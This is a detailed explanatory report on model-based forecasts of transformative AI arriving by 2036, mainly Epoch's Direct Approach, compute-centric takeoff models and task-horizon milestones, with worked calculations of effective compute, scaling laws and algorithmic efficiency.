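# The probability of transformative AI by 2036 in scaling-law, compute-centric and task-horizon models

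## What the ten percent question asks

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters have estimated when it will arrive by surveying experts, comparing computers with the brain, and using their own judgement. Since 2022, they have also used three other kinds of quantitative model. Each projects a current measurement forward and gives a probability that TAI, or a milestone near it, will arrive by a given year.

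One kind of model extrapolates neural scaling laws, the regular curves along which an AI system's errors fall as computing power and data increase. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does this in its 2023 Direct Approach model. The model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system whose writing, over roughly the length of a scientific paper, a human judge could not reliably tell from an expert's. It then projects spending, chips and training methods along their historical trends to estimate the year in which the available computing power will pass that requirement.

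Compute-centric simulations include the economy in the model. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, simulates a loop in which investment buys better AI, and the AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up further improvement. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines this loop with a standard model of economic growth, so that extra output also funds more investment.

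The third approach starts from the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates this length for a given reliability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extends the trend in task length in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) to the point where AI could do all of a leading company's coding, and simulates what happens to AI research from there.

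### Why 2036, and why ten percent

The ten percent figure and the 2036 date both go back to May 2016, when Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability of TAI within twenty years at ten percent or more. He called that view moderately robust and was highly confident only that the probability was at least one percent. The estimate helped decide how high a priority Open Philanthropy would give to the risks of AI. Karnofsky had no model of the kind this report covers. He found few useful trends to extrapolate and relied largely on long conversations with a few technical advisers.

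Later forecasts also used 2036. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. He used only base rates and the time and effort that researchers had already spent without success. According to an Epoch AI explainer, his central estimate for 2036 was 8%, on condition that nobody had built AGI yet. The same year, in *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky repeated his own forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

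People first had to defend the ten percent estimate against the charge that it was too high. A decade later, the question is whether anyone can still defend a lower number, and what they would have to believe about the inputs to do so. "By 2036" means by the end of 2036, which is nearly eight months longer than Karnofsky's twenty years. In tables, a probability of TAI "before 2036" covers one year less.

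### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find methods that reach the same level of ability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

Suppose a company trains a system with 10^25 FLOP. Three years later it trains another with 10^26 FLOP, using new methods that reach the same performance with a fifth of the compute. Matching the new run with the old methods would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so effective compute has risen fiftyfold although physical compute rose only tenfold. Forecasters usually measure this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because they can then add the gains from different sources. Here, 1 OOM from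 physical compute and 0.7 from better methods make 1.7. If TAI requires 10^29 effective FLOP, 2.3 OOMs remain, and growth of 1 OOM a year would cover them in a little over two years.

Davidson further splits the physical part into dollars spent on the largest training run and FLOP per dollar. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about spending, chips or methods separately, and an error in one can offset an error in another.

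The concept rests on the strong assumption that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of the reference year. Davidson uses 2020 and gives that year's experts two to five years to experiment with the extra compute before the final training run. On this view, better ideas only reduce the compute needed to train AGI. This approach leaves out any ability that no amount of 2020-style training could produce, so anyone who thinks AGI needs such an ability has reason to distrust all of its estimates. *GATE* acknowledges a milder limitation, that a single number for algorithmic progress misses improvements that help more at one scale of compute than at another.

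Epoch AI states its compute requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms, while Davidson uses 2020 algorithms. If methods improved tenfold between 2020 and 2023, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP on Epoch's scale is the same as 10^33 on Davidson's, and a reader who compared the raw figures would see a disagreement that does not exist.

### What counts as arrival

A probability "by 2036" means little without a definition of the event being forecast. In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed earlier forecasts and warned that they used different definitions of TAI and AGI, and so forecast slightly different things. The newer models differ at least as much in what they forecast.

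Davidson separates AI that could "readily perform" a task from AI that could "readily automate" it. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of every human who does it. Matthew Barnett calculated in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) that the world's AI hardware could manage at most about 10^22 FLOP per second. If a human brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, that is equivalent to ten million human workers, compared with a human labour force of around three billion. Even software as good as a person at everything would therefore have left most of the world's work to people that year, because there were too few chips to run enough copies.

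The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones of increasing capability. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

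| Forecast | Event that counts as arrival | Position relative to economic transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Effective compute passes the requirement | Before it: a developer could train the system, but may not yet have done so |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks | Close: the copies can run, but adoption may lag |
| *GATE* | No single event: AI takes over a rising share of labour tasks | Closest: the model calculates economic output as well |
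| AI Futures Project, AC | AI can replace a leading company's coders | Well before it |
| Lifland and colleagues, SAR | AI can replace a leading company's researchers | Before it |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Close: physical work and adoption remain |

AC and SAR describe automation inside AI companies, and other workplaces might look much the same a week after either one arrives. They matter to the date of TAI because they could speed up later progress, and how much they would do so is one of the main points on which the models differ. TED-AI is much closer to Karnofsky's idea of TAI. His detailed definition included AI able to do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages, and AI able to do all the scientific work behind some other transformative technology. TED-AI would very likely qualify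 by the second route. The step from SAR to TED-AI is the least certain, though, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough.

Barnett's definition, at the far end of the range, is based on AI's effects rather than its capability. TAI arrives in the first year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak. (A similar jump in energy use would also count, as would the death of most of humanity.) This transformation can't happen until the factories, chips and customers are in place, and Barnett expected adoption alone to take more than a year.

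If the milestones come in the order AC, SAR, TED-AI, explosive growth, a later one cannot be more probable by a given date than an earlier one. Someone could consistently assign a 60% probability to AC by 2036 and 8% to growth of 30% a year by then. Slow adoption is a good argument against Barnett's event but a poor one against TAI as defined at the start, because that definition already assumes wide deployment, so a sceptic who puts TAI below ten percent needs an argument about capability.

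### Reading a probability from simulated runs

The inputs to these models are uncertain, so their authors give each one a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each input, steps through the years, and records when the milestone arrives, if it does. It repeats this many times with new draws. In the Direct Approach, Epoch AI defines the probability of TAI by a given year as the percentage of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. If effective compute has passed the requirement in 3,000 of 10,000 runs by the end of 2036, the probability is 30%.

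That percentage reflects the ranges the modellers chose for their inputs. Epoch took some of its ranges from historical data and others from a poll of its own staff. The polled ranges include the one for how much worse human judges are than an ideal judge at spotting machine-written text, which Epoch calls perhaps the most subjective of all. All ten thousand runs use the same equations with different inputs, so the percentage doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong.

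Hidden conditions can also change the figures. Until January 2024, Epoch's charts showed probabilities conditional on TAI arriving by 2100, which raised all of them. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a reader who expects a treaty or a moratorium would need to lower their probabilities.

### Model output and overall belief

Epoch AI warns that the outputs of the Direct Approach are not its creators' all-things-considered views. The model's default settings gave 57% by 2030, but in May 2023 Barnett, who helped devise the approach, put his own probability at 18% before 2030. The gap is due partly to his stricter definition and partly to factors outside the model, such as regulation, war and the possibility that the model is wrong.

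In December 2025, Eli Lifland set his median date for AC at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, citing unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. Davidson kept his median of about three years for the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate them all, but he widened the range around it, moving his 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3 and his 90th from 12.5 years to 20.

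Judgement sometimes gives higher probabilities than explicit models do. In Epoch AI's review, which weighted each forecast by how much the staff trusted it, the average probability of TAI or AGI by 2050 was 27% for explicit models and 57% for personal or group judgements. Several of the models rely on long historical base rates and don't account for recent progress in AI.

Suppose a sceptic accepts that a model gives a 40% probability of transformative AI by 2036, but would say 3% if the model were worthless. Her overall probability is a weighted average of the two, and it stays below 10% only if she gives the model less than about 19% of the weight. To justify an estimate that low, she needs a reason to think the model is probably useless or a reason to change its inputs, not just general remarks about the uncertainty of forecasting.

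### Updating an old forecast when nothing has arrived

Several of these forecasts date from 2023 or earlier, and part of their probability fell on years that have since passed. Write P26 for the probability an old forecast gave to arrival by the end of 2026, and P36 for the probability it gave to arrival by the end of 2036. If 2026 ends without the milestone, the updated probability is

P(by 2036 | not by 2026) = (P36 − P26) / (1 − P26)

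If 200 of 1,000 simulated runs reach the milestone by the end of 2026 and 650 reach it by the end of 2036, the forecast for 2036 is 65%. Once 2026 ends without the milestone, the 200 early runs are ruled out. Of the remaining 800, 450 reach it in the next ten years, so the forecast drops to 450 / 800, or about 56%.

Non-arrival lowers the probability of arrival by 2036 if the forecast gave the early years some probability and did not treat arrival by 2036 as certain. The drop is rarely large. With P26 at 20%, the original P36 would have to be under 28% for the updated figure to be below ten percent. A forecast that started at 65% would need other evidence to fall that low.

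Such evidence may also move a forecast earlier. The formula uses only the fact that the milestone has not arrived, and leaves out what people have since learned about spending, chips, algorithms and the speed of research. Modellers can include those facts by the same method, discarding the runs that don't match them. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026, after METR's estimates implied that AI was already making AI progress at one leading company about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by that month. They kept the runs that matched it, and their forecasts moved earlier. But an observation that had so low a probability under the model is also a reason to doubt the model, and the remaining runs are of a kind that Lifland and colleagues had thought improbable three months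 before.

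## Extrapolating scaling laws: Epoch's Direct Approach

A forecast based on effective compute needs an estimate of how much TAI would require. The most influential earlier attempt, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, used six comparisons with biology, and its estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to derive an estimate from scaling laws instead. They argue that if an expert cannot tell a language model's long scientific texts from a human scientist's, the model must be at least as competent as the scientist. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to train such a model.

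### From training loss to a judge's verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss, now known as the Chinchilla law after one of their language models:

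L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, so the loss approaches E. DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Even a perfect imitator of human writing would have some loss, because people do not write predictably. In information theory, the loss is the sum of the entropy of human text, which no predictor can avoid, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities are from the true ones. Barnett and Besiroglu take E to be the entropy, so the other two terms, together called the reducible loss, are the divergence. This reading suits a system trained only to predict the next token because, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains,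 that objective amounts to matching the distribution of the training data.

The divergence also sets how quickly a judge could detect the imitation. Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and begins at even odds. After each token, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of the probability that a human would write it to the probability that the language model would. On average, the logarithm of her odds moves towards the truth by the divergence per token. She stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1 one way or the other and their logarithm is about 2.2. She will be right nine times in ten, so the average net movement by the time she stops is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The average number of tokens she reads is therefore 1.76 divided by the divergence. (Strictly, the training loss gives the divergence for a judge who is reading human text. The rate for one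 reading machine text can differ, and the method in effect treats the two as equal.)

Real judges are worse than this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they draw the same conclusions as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant "slowdown factor" s. A judge who notices only one fiftieth of the evidence has a slowdown of 50, and the number of tokens becomes

k = 1.76 × s / divergence

Epoch calls k the language model's k-performance and illustrates it with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from a human grandmaster, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

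### A requirement in FLOP

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For any compute budget C, one split between parameters and data gives the lowest loss. With DeepMind's estimates, the reducible loss at that split is about 1,070 × C^(−0.1535), so ten times as much compute cuts it by 30%. For the original Chinchilla, trained with nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the reducible loss is about 0.24. An ideal judge would need about seven tokens to identify Chinchilla's writing, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 390, or a few paragraphs.

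Epoch's default for the slowdown has a median of 53.1. For the length of text over which the judge must fail, Epoch AI started from the typical scientific manuscript, which it puts at 5,600 tokens, and chose an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. With those two values the calculation is short:

- Divergence needed: 1.76 × 53.1 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0045
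- Compute needed: (1,070 / 0.0045)^(1/0.1535) ≈ 10^35 FLOP

(Epoch's page prints A as 306, apparently a slip for 406. With 306 the requirement would be less than half as large, which hardly matters on this scale.)

The exponent matters much more. Because the loss falls slowly, a text ten times as long, or a judge who needs a tenth as much text, raises the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Using the 5,600 tokens of one typical manuscript instead of 21,000 lowers the requirement from 10^35 to about 2 × 10^31. Text length and the judge's slowdown are also the two inputs with the least data behind them. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence.

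### Why the figure is an upper bound

Indistinguishable writing may be sufficient for competence, but it is not necessary. A Go program, for example, can play superbly without playing like a person. Developers may therefore find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than perfecting an imitation of human text, and TAI could arrive with less compute than the formula gives. Barnett and Besiroglu call this upper bound "soft" because it holds only if the chosen length, slowdown and scaling law are right.

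In July 2023, Epoch began to correct for this in its forecast. It thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models of the present kind remained dominant. It therefore multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. For example, a requirement of 10^35.1 FLOP is 10.1 orders of magnitude above 10^25, and the correction reduces it to 7.2 orders of magnitude above, or about 10^32.2 FLOP. The correction, which is based on opinion rather than measurement, divides the central estimate by roughly 800.

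Some of Epoch's draws put the requirement below 10^25 FLOP, a scale that developers had already reached without producing TAI. To account for this, Epoch treated TAI as an event that could happen at random in any year, at a rate that rises with the size of the largest training run. It then updated on eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one at 10^25, all without TAI, which gradually moved probability away from the lowest requirements. Deleting the draws below 10^25 would have left an abrupt cutoff in the distribution, with values just above 10^25 untouched, although the failure at 10^25 is evidence against them too.

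### From the requirement to a date

For each simulated year, the program calculates effective compute by multiplying the dollars spent on the largest training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Spending and algorithms grow exponentially towards limits, which Epoch imposes with the function

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is the uncapped value and l the limit. When v is far below l, the function returns almost exactly v. When the two are equal it returns 63% of the limit, and it never goes above l.

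Spending starts at $61 million in 2023, Epoch's tentative figure for the largest run that year. Spending can't exceed a share of gross world product whose median is 0.14%, or about $165 billion for the 2023 economy.

FLOP per dollar depends on the speed of the best chips, the gain from designing chips specially for AI (capped at a factor of 250), and how long owners keep a chip. Owners keep a chip for three years if chips improve by 30% a year, rising to twelve years if improvement stops. In 2023 a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP.

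Epoch projects algorithmic progress from the rate measured in computer vision, which it multiplies by a factor with a median of 0.66 because progress towards TAI may be slower. It also limits the total gain, and the median limit is 5.2 orders of magnitude.

A single run with middle values can be worked out by hand. In 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 6.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) short of the shifted requirement of 10^32.2. In the latest defaults, spending nearly triples each year, which adds 0.47 OOM. Hardware adds 0.21 OOM a year, from chips that improve by 30% and a further 0.1 OOM from specialisation. Algorithms add 0.34, for a total of slightly over 1 OOM a year. By 2030, the cap has lowered spending from about $120 billion to about $90 billion, but effective compute has still grown by 7.0 OOM, so the run passes the requirement that year.

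### How the default forecast moved from 2036 to 2029

When Epoch released the forecast in May 2023, its median arrival year for transformative AI was 2036. Hadshar, who also ran the model with forecasters' much slower inputs, reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the original defaults gave a 70% probability of arrival by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The latest defaults give a median of 2029, with 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

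Two sets of changes in Epoch's list of updates explain the difference. At the end of July 2023, Epoch introduced the downward shift in the requirement and replaced its staff poll on algorithmic progress with the slower rate estimated from computer vision. On 20 October, it raised both growth inputs. For spending, it switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the steeper trend for all significant runs.

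| Defaults | Spending growth per year (80% range) | Algorithmic progress in OOM per year, before the 0.66 factor (80% range) | Central requirement (FLOP) | Arrival by hand | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 34–91% | 0.35–0.75 | 10^35.1 | 2036 | 2036 |
| End of July 2023 | 34–91% | 0.21–0.65 | 10^32.2 | 2033 | 2033 |
| After 20 October 2023 | 146–246% | 0.24–0.78 | 10^32.2 | 2030 | 2029 |

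The hand calculations use the middle of each range and the same hardware growth throughout. The reported 2033 comes from *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 review from the research group Convergence Analysis. The review does not give the date of the settings it used, but its result fits the July settings. Rebuilding the simulation from the appendix to Epoch's page gives the older forecast, because the appendix's equations still contain the May values for spending (centred on 62.7% growth a year) and for algorithms (centred on 0.55 OOM).

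The largest single change in this hand calculation comes from reinterpreting the upper bound, which alone moves the date from 2036 to 2032. Slower algorithmic progress then delays it by one year, and the October changes bring it forward by three, two of them because of spending. With the October growth rates but without the reinterpretation, the central run would still give 2035.

Since then, spending has grown at a rate closer to the October input than the May one. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so spending on the largest training run may have grown more slowly.

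### The probability for 2036

The May 2023 version has a median of 2036, which means about a 50% probability of TAI by that year. The code behind the forecast, Epoch AI's *timelines-direct-approach*, includes a sample run with the same median, in which the probability reaches 10% in 2026. If 2026 ends without TAI, the probability of TAI by 2036 falls to (50 − 10) / 90, or 44%.

The 2036 probability in the latest version of the Direct Approach has to be interpolated between 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. A straight line gives 65%, but the curve rises steeply around 2030 and must flatten later, so the model's actual value is probably higher, perhaps 70 to 75%. The same version gave 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2029, which suggests about 20% by the end of 2026. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the 2036 probability falls from 65% to 56%, or from 75% to 69%.

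This update assumes that a developer with enough effective compute would have used it to build TAI. If developers had passed the requirement in 2025 but spent the compute on something else, the result would look the same as if they hadn't reached it.

Barnett's own forecast from May 2023 starts from similar material. He centred his estimate of the compute required on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, and then allowed for regulation, war and errors in the framework. His essay, published by Epoch AI, gave a 47% probability of TAI before 2043. His table gives 34% before 2035 and 43% before 2040, which implies about 38% by the end of 2036. He gave only about 1% to the first four years, so if TAI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the probability falls only to 37%. His forecast is for a much more demanding event, growth of 30% in gross world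 product in one year or something equally drastic. He thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no major delays or disasters.

### Whether indistinguishable writing shows competence

Everything so far depends on the assumption that a system that can write like a scientist is as competent as one. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if a system were less competent than the people it imitates, its output would contain defects that a judge could use to identify it.

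The inference to competence is hard to fault for the ideal judge. But the default judge is about 53 times slower and may overlook exactly what matters. For example, a paper with invented measurements can read just like one with real measurements until somebody repeats the experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which would catch more of these cases, but a judge with such help should also have a much smaller slowdown. A stricter judge makes the inference safer but raises the compute requirement. Setting the slowdown between 2 and 5 in *Now this is forecasting* moved the median arrival from 2033 to 2076, while a milder change, to between 5 and 100, moved it only to 2039.

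The length of the text raises a similar difficulty. A 5,600-token paper may follow a year of failed experiments, discarded ideas and arguments between colleagues that it doesn't mention. If the test is coherent work over that whole process, the right k is much larger. In *Now this is forecasting*, multiplying the range by ten, as if the judge had to read ten papers instead of one, moved the median to 2057. Epoch replies that good papers would have to come from a process that does good science, and that the hard part of automating intellectual work is getting a machine to think reliably over long sequences. That makes length reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show that one paper is long enough.

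The forecaster Nuño Sempere found the approach elegant but disliked how it models the judge. His *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) points out that people who knew they were updating too slowly could simply update faster. He suspected that judges also take some evidence as pointing the wrong way. A language model might also write almost perfectly most of the time but occasionally give itself away completely, like an image generator that draws a mangled hand. An average rate of evidence would then describe the judge's task badly. He was less sure what to make of the assumption that language is ergodic, meaning that a long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole. A text that reports a new discovery may not resemble any earlier sample. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that natural language does not strictly meet the assumption and use it as an approximation.

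Evidence from benchmarks supports a weaker claim, that ability rises smoothly with compute. Epoch AI cites work by David Owen in which average scores over broad sets of tasks rose fairly predictably with scale. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law in the training budget describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. (They also call their method a direct approach, but it has no judge and is unrelated to Epoch's.) These results make sudden gaps between loss and ability less likely. However, they concern short questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about a year of research. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six AI models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This result would count against the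 central assumption only if a careful judge also could not distinguish the models' reports from a good researcher's.

### The floor under the loss

The value of E depends on the training method and the text used. DeepMind estimated it from language models trained on internet data, and scientific papers have their own entropy. Barnett replies that power laws appear across many kinds of data with very similar exponents, even where the other coefficients differ. A forecaster who thinks science is harder to learn can correct for this, for example by adding 2 orders of magnitude to the requirement. In the hand calculation, that would delay arrival by about two years.

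The reply addresses how fast the loss falls, but not the value it approaches. In the central case, the divergence has to shrink to 0.0045, about a quarter of one percent of E. If the true entropy of the text is 0.01 lower than DeepMind's E, because this kind of language model can never learn some pattern in human writing at any size, then the divergence never falls below 0.01, and the default judge will identify the machine after about 9,300 tokens at most. No amount of compute would get the system to 21,000 tokens, so the upper bound would not exist for that kind of training, though a better kind could still have one.

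The estimates are far too imprecise to rule this out. In April 2024, Epoch's researchers tried to reproduce part of DeepMind's fit and found that it did not match the data, which they had reconstructed from a published graph. DeepMind's reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 data points, but DeepMind probably had about 400. *Now this is forecasting* put the corrected coefficients, which came from a new fit to the same experiments, into an older notebook version of the forecast. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, the median arrival year moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of arrival by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The notebook's other assumptions differ from those of the main forecast, so the size of the change is more informative than the dates.

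Researchers can also change the floor. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied training with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, because compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. With the usual recipes, repeating the text and enlarging the network eventually made results worse. With far stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its data, the loss kept falling along a power law towards a limit that depends on both the recipe and the data. Kim and colleagues used this limit to compare recipes.

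Their work also matters for the dates, because the Chinchilla law assumes that fresh text grows along with compute. In the hand calculation above, physical compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP in 2030. Under the law, the best split of that compute between model size and data would use roughly 8 × 10^15 tokens, about 6,000 times as many as DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Epoch responded in 2023 that data needs grow only about half as fast as compute, measured in orders of magnitude, that low-quality internet text would last until at least 2030, and that images, video and machine-generated text could add to it.

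### Training that no longer imitates people

DeepMind fitted its law to language models that learn only by predicting text. Developers now follow that stage with extensive reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Training a system this way to prove theorems or repair software doesn't reward it for writing like a person. Its output may become easier to distinguish from human text as its work improves, in which case the reducible loss no longer tracks its ability.

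Epoch's framework allows for this because the compute requirement was meant as an upper bound. Reinforcement learning is the kind of method Epoch had in mind when it lowered the requirement to account for approaches that need less compute. If it works well, TAI will take less compute than imitating human text would, and the forecast date will be too late.

The timing is harder to defend. The simulation assumes that each additional dollar of training moves a system along the Chinchilla curve, but compute spent on reinforcement learning has different returns, which the 2022 experiments could not measure. A forecaster can count the benefits of reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress. But the forecast's rate of algorithmic progress comes from computer vision, by way of a staff poll, and it would then have to cover a kind of training that the original measurements did not include.

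## Measured growth in algorithmic efficiency

The Direct Approach's central run uses a rate of algorithmic progress measured on image classifiers, 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, or slightly more than a doubling. Most measurements on language models give higher rates. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's models with less compute than outsiders had assumed.

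### Two ways to measure it

The simpler method is to compare how much compute systems from different years needed to reach the same score. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 classifier, took 44 times less training compute, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

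The comparison only works for scores that the old system could reach. For a new ability, the old methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute, and including such cases would make the efficiency gain equally large. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought that the 44-fold gain might greatly understate progress, and that efficiency at a given ability may often rise faster before anyone has achieved it than afterwards. Nobody has achieved TAI yet, so if they are right, the measured rates are too low for forecasting it. But they offered this as a limiting argument and did not try to measure the effect.

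The other method adds time to a scaling law. A simple version lets the two coefficients of the Chinchilla law shrink each year:

L = E + A·e^(−a·t)·N^(−α) + B·e^(−b·t)·D^(−β)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates to be estimated. Each year, the network needed to reach a given loss shrinks by a factor of e^(a/α), and the dataset by a factor of e^(b/β). Training compute is proportional to N × D, so it falls by a factor of e^(a/α + b/β). With DeepMind's exponents of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, rates of a = 0.17 and b = 0.14 would cut the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.5 + 0.5), or 2.7, each year.

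Developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. To separate the effect of time from the effect of scale, researchers would ideally have large old models and small new ones to compare.

### From threefold to sixfold a year

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a law of this kind to image classifiers in 2022 and found progress of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

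*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency rose 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Whitfill has argued that correcting for the way compute and methods rose together could reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten. Spread over eleven years, the corrected total would be about a doubling each year.

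Both estimates stop before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and depend on heavy reinforcement learning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered the first of these by measuring capability instead of loss. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a rescaled version that Epoch AI keeps up to date.) They then related capability C to training compute F:

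C = k·ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models built with the same recipe at several sizes. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and the average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is 5.9, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

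This result is fairly consistent with estimated growth in training compute. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms account for 0.30 units of that rise. Training compute would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year to account for the other 0.25 units, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models.

The slope is the weakest part of the estimate. The first two LLaMA families imply efficiency gains of 5 and 4 times a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies 20 times. Ho and colleagues distrust the third figure but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Their central estimate rises to 9 times a year if they track the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models.

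| Estimate | Systems | Gain per year | OOM per year | Range of gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.23 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 0.4 | 1.6–4.5× (Epoch's 80% range) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 0.43 | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Language models up to 2025 | 6× | 0.77 | 1–50× |
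| Ho and colleagues, best methods | Language models up to 2025 | 9× | 0.95 | 3–40× |

The jump from threefold to sixfold partly reflects a change in what researchers measured. Benchmark scores include gains from reinforcement learning, which the earlier work on predicting text left out. They also include gains from the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering, which does not count as training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Spread over three years, that step adds 0.33 OOM a year. Without it, the sixfold rate would drop to about 2.8-fold, close to the older estimate. Sixfold therefore fits forecasts that assume a comparable step every few years, and about threefold fits those that assume none in the next decade.

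### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, the loss after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, and attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

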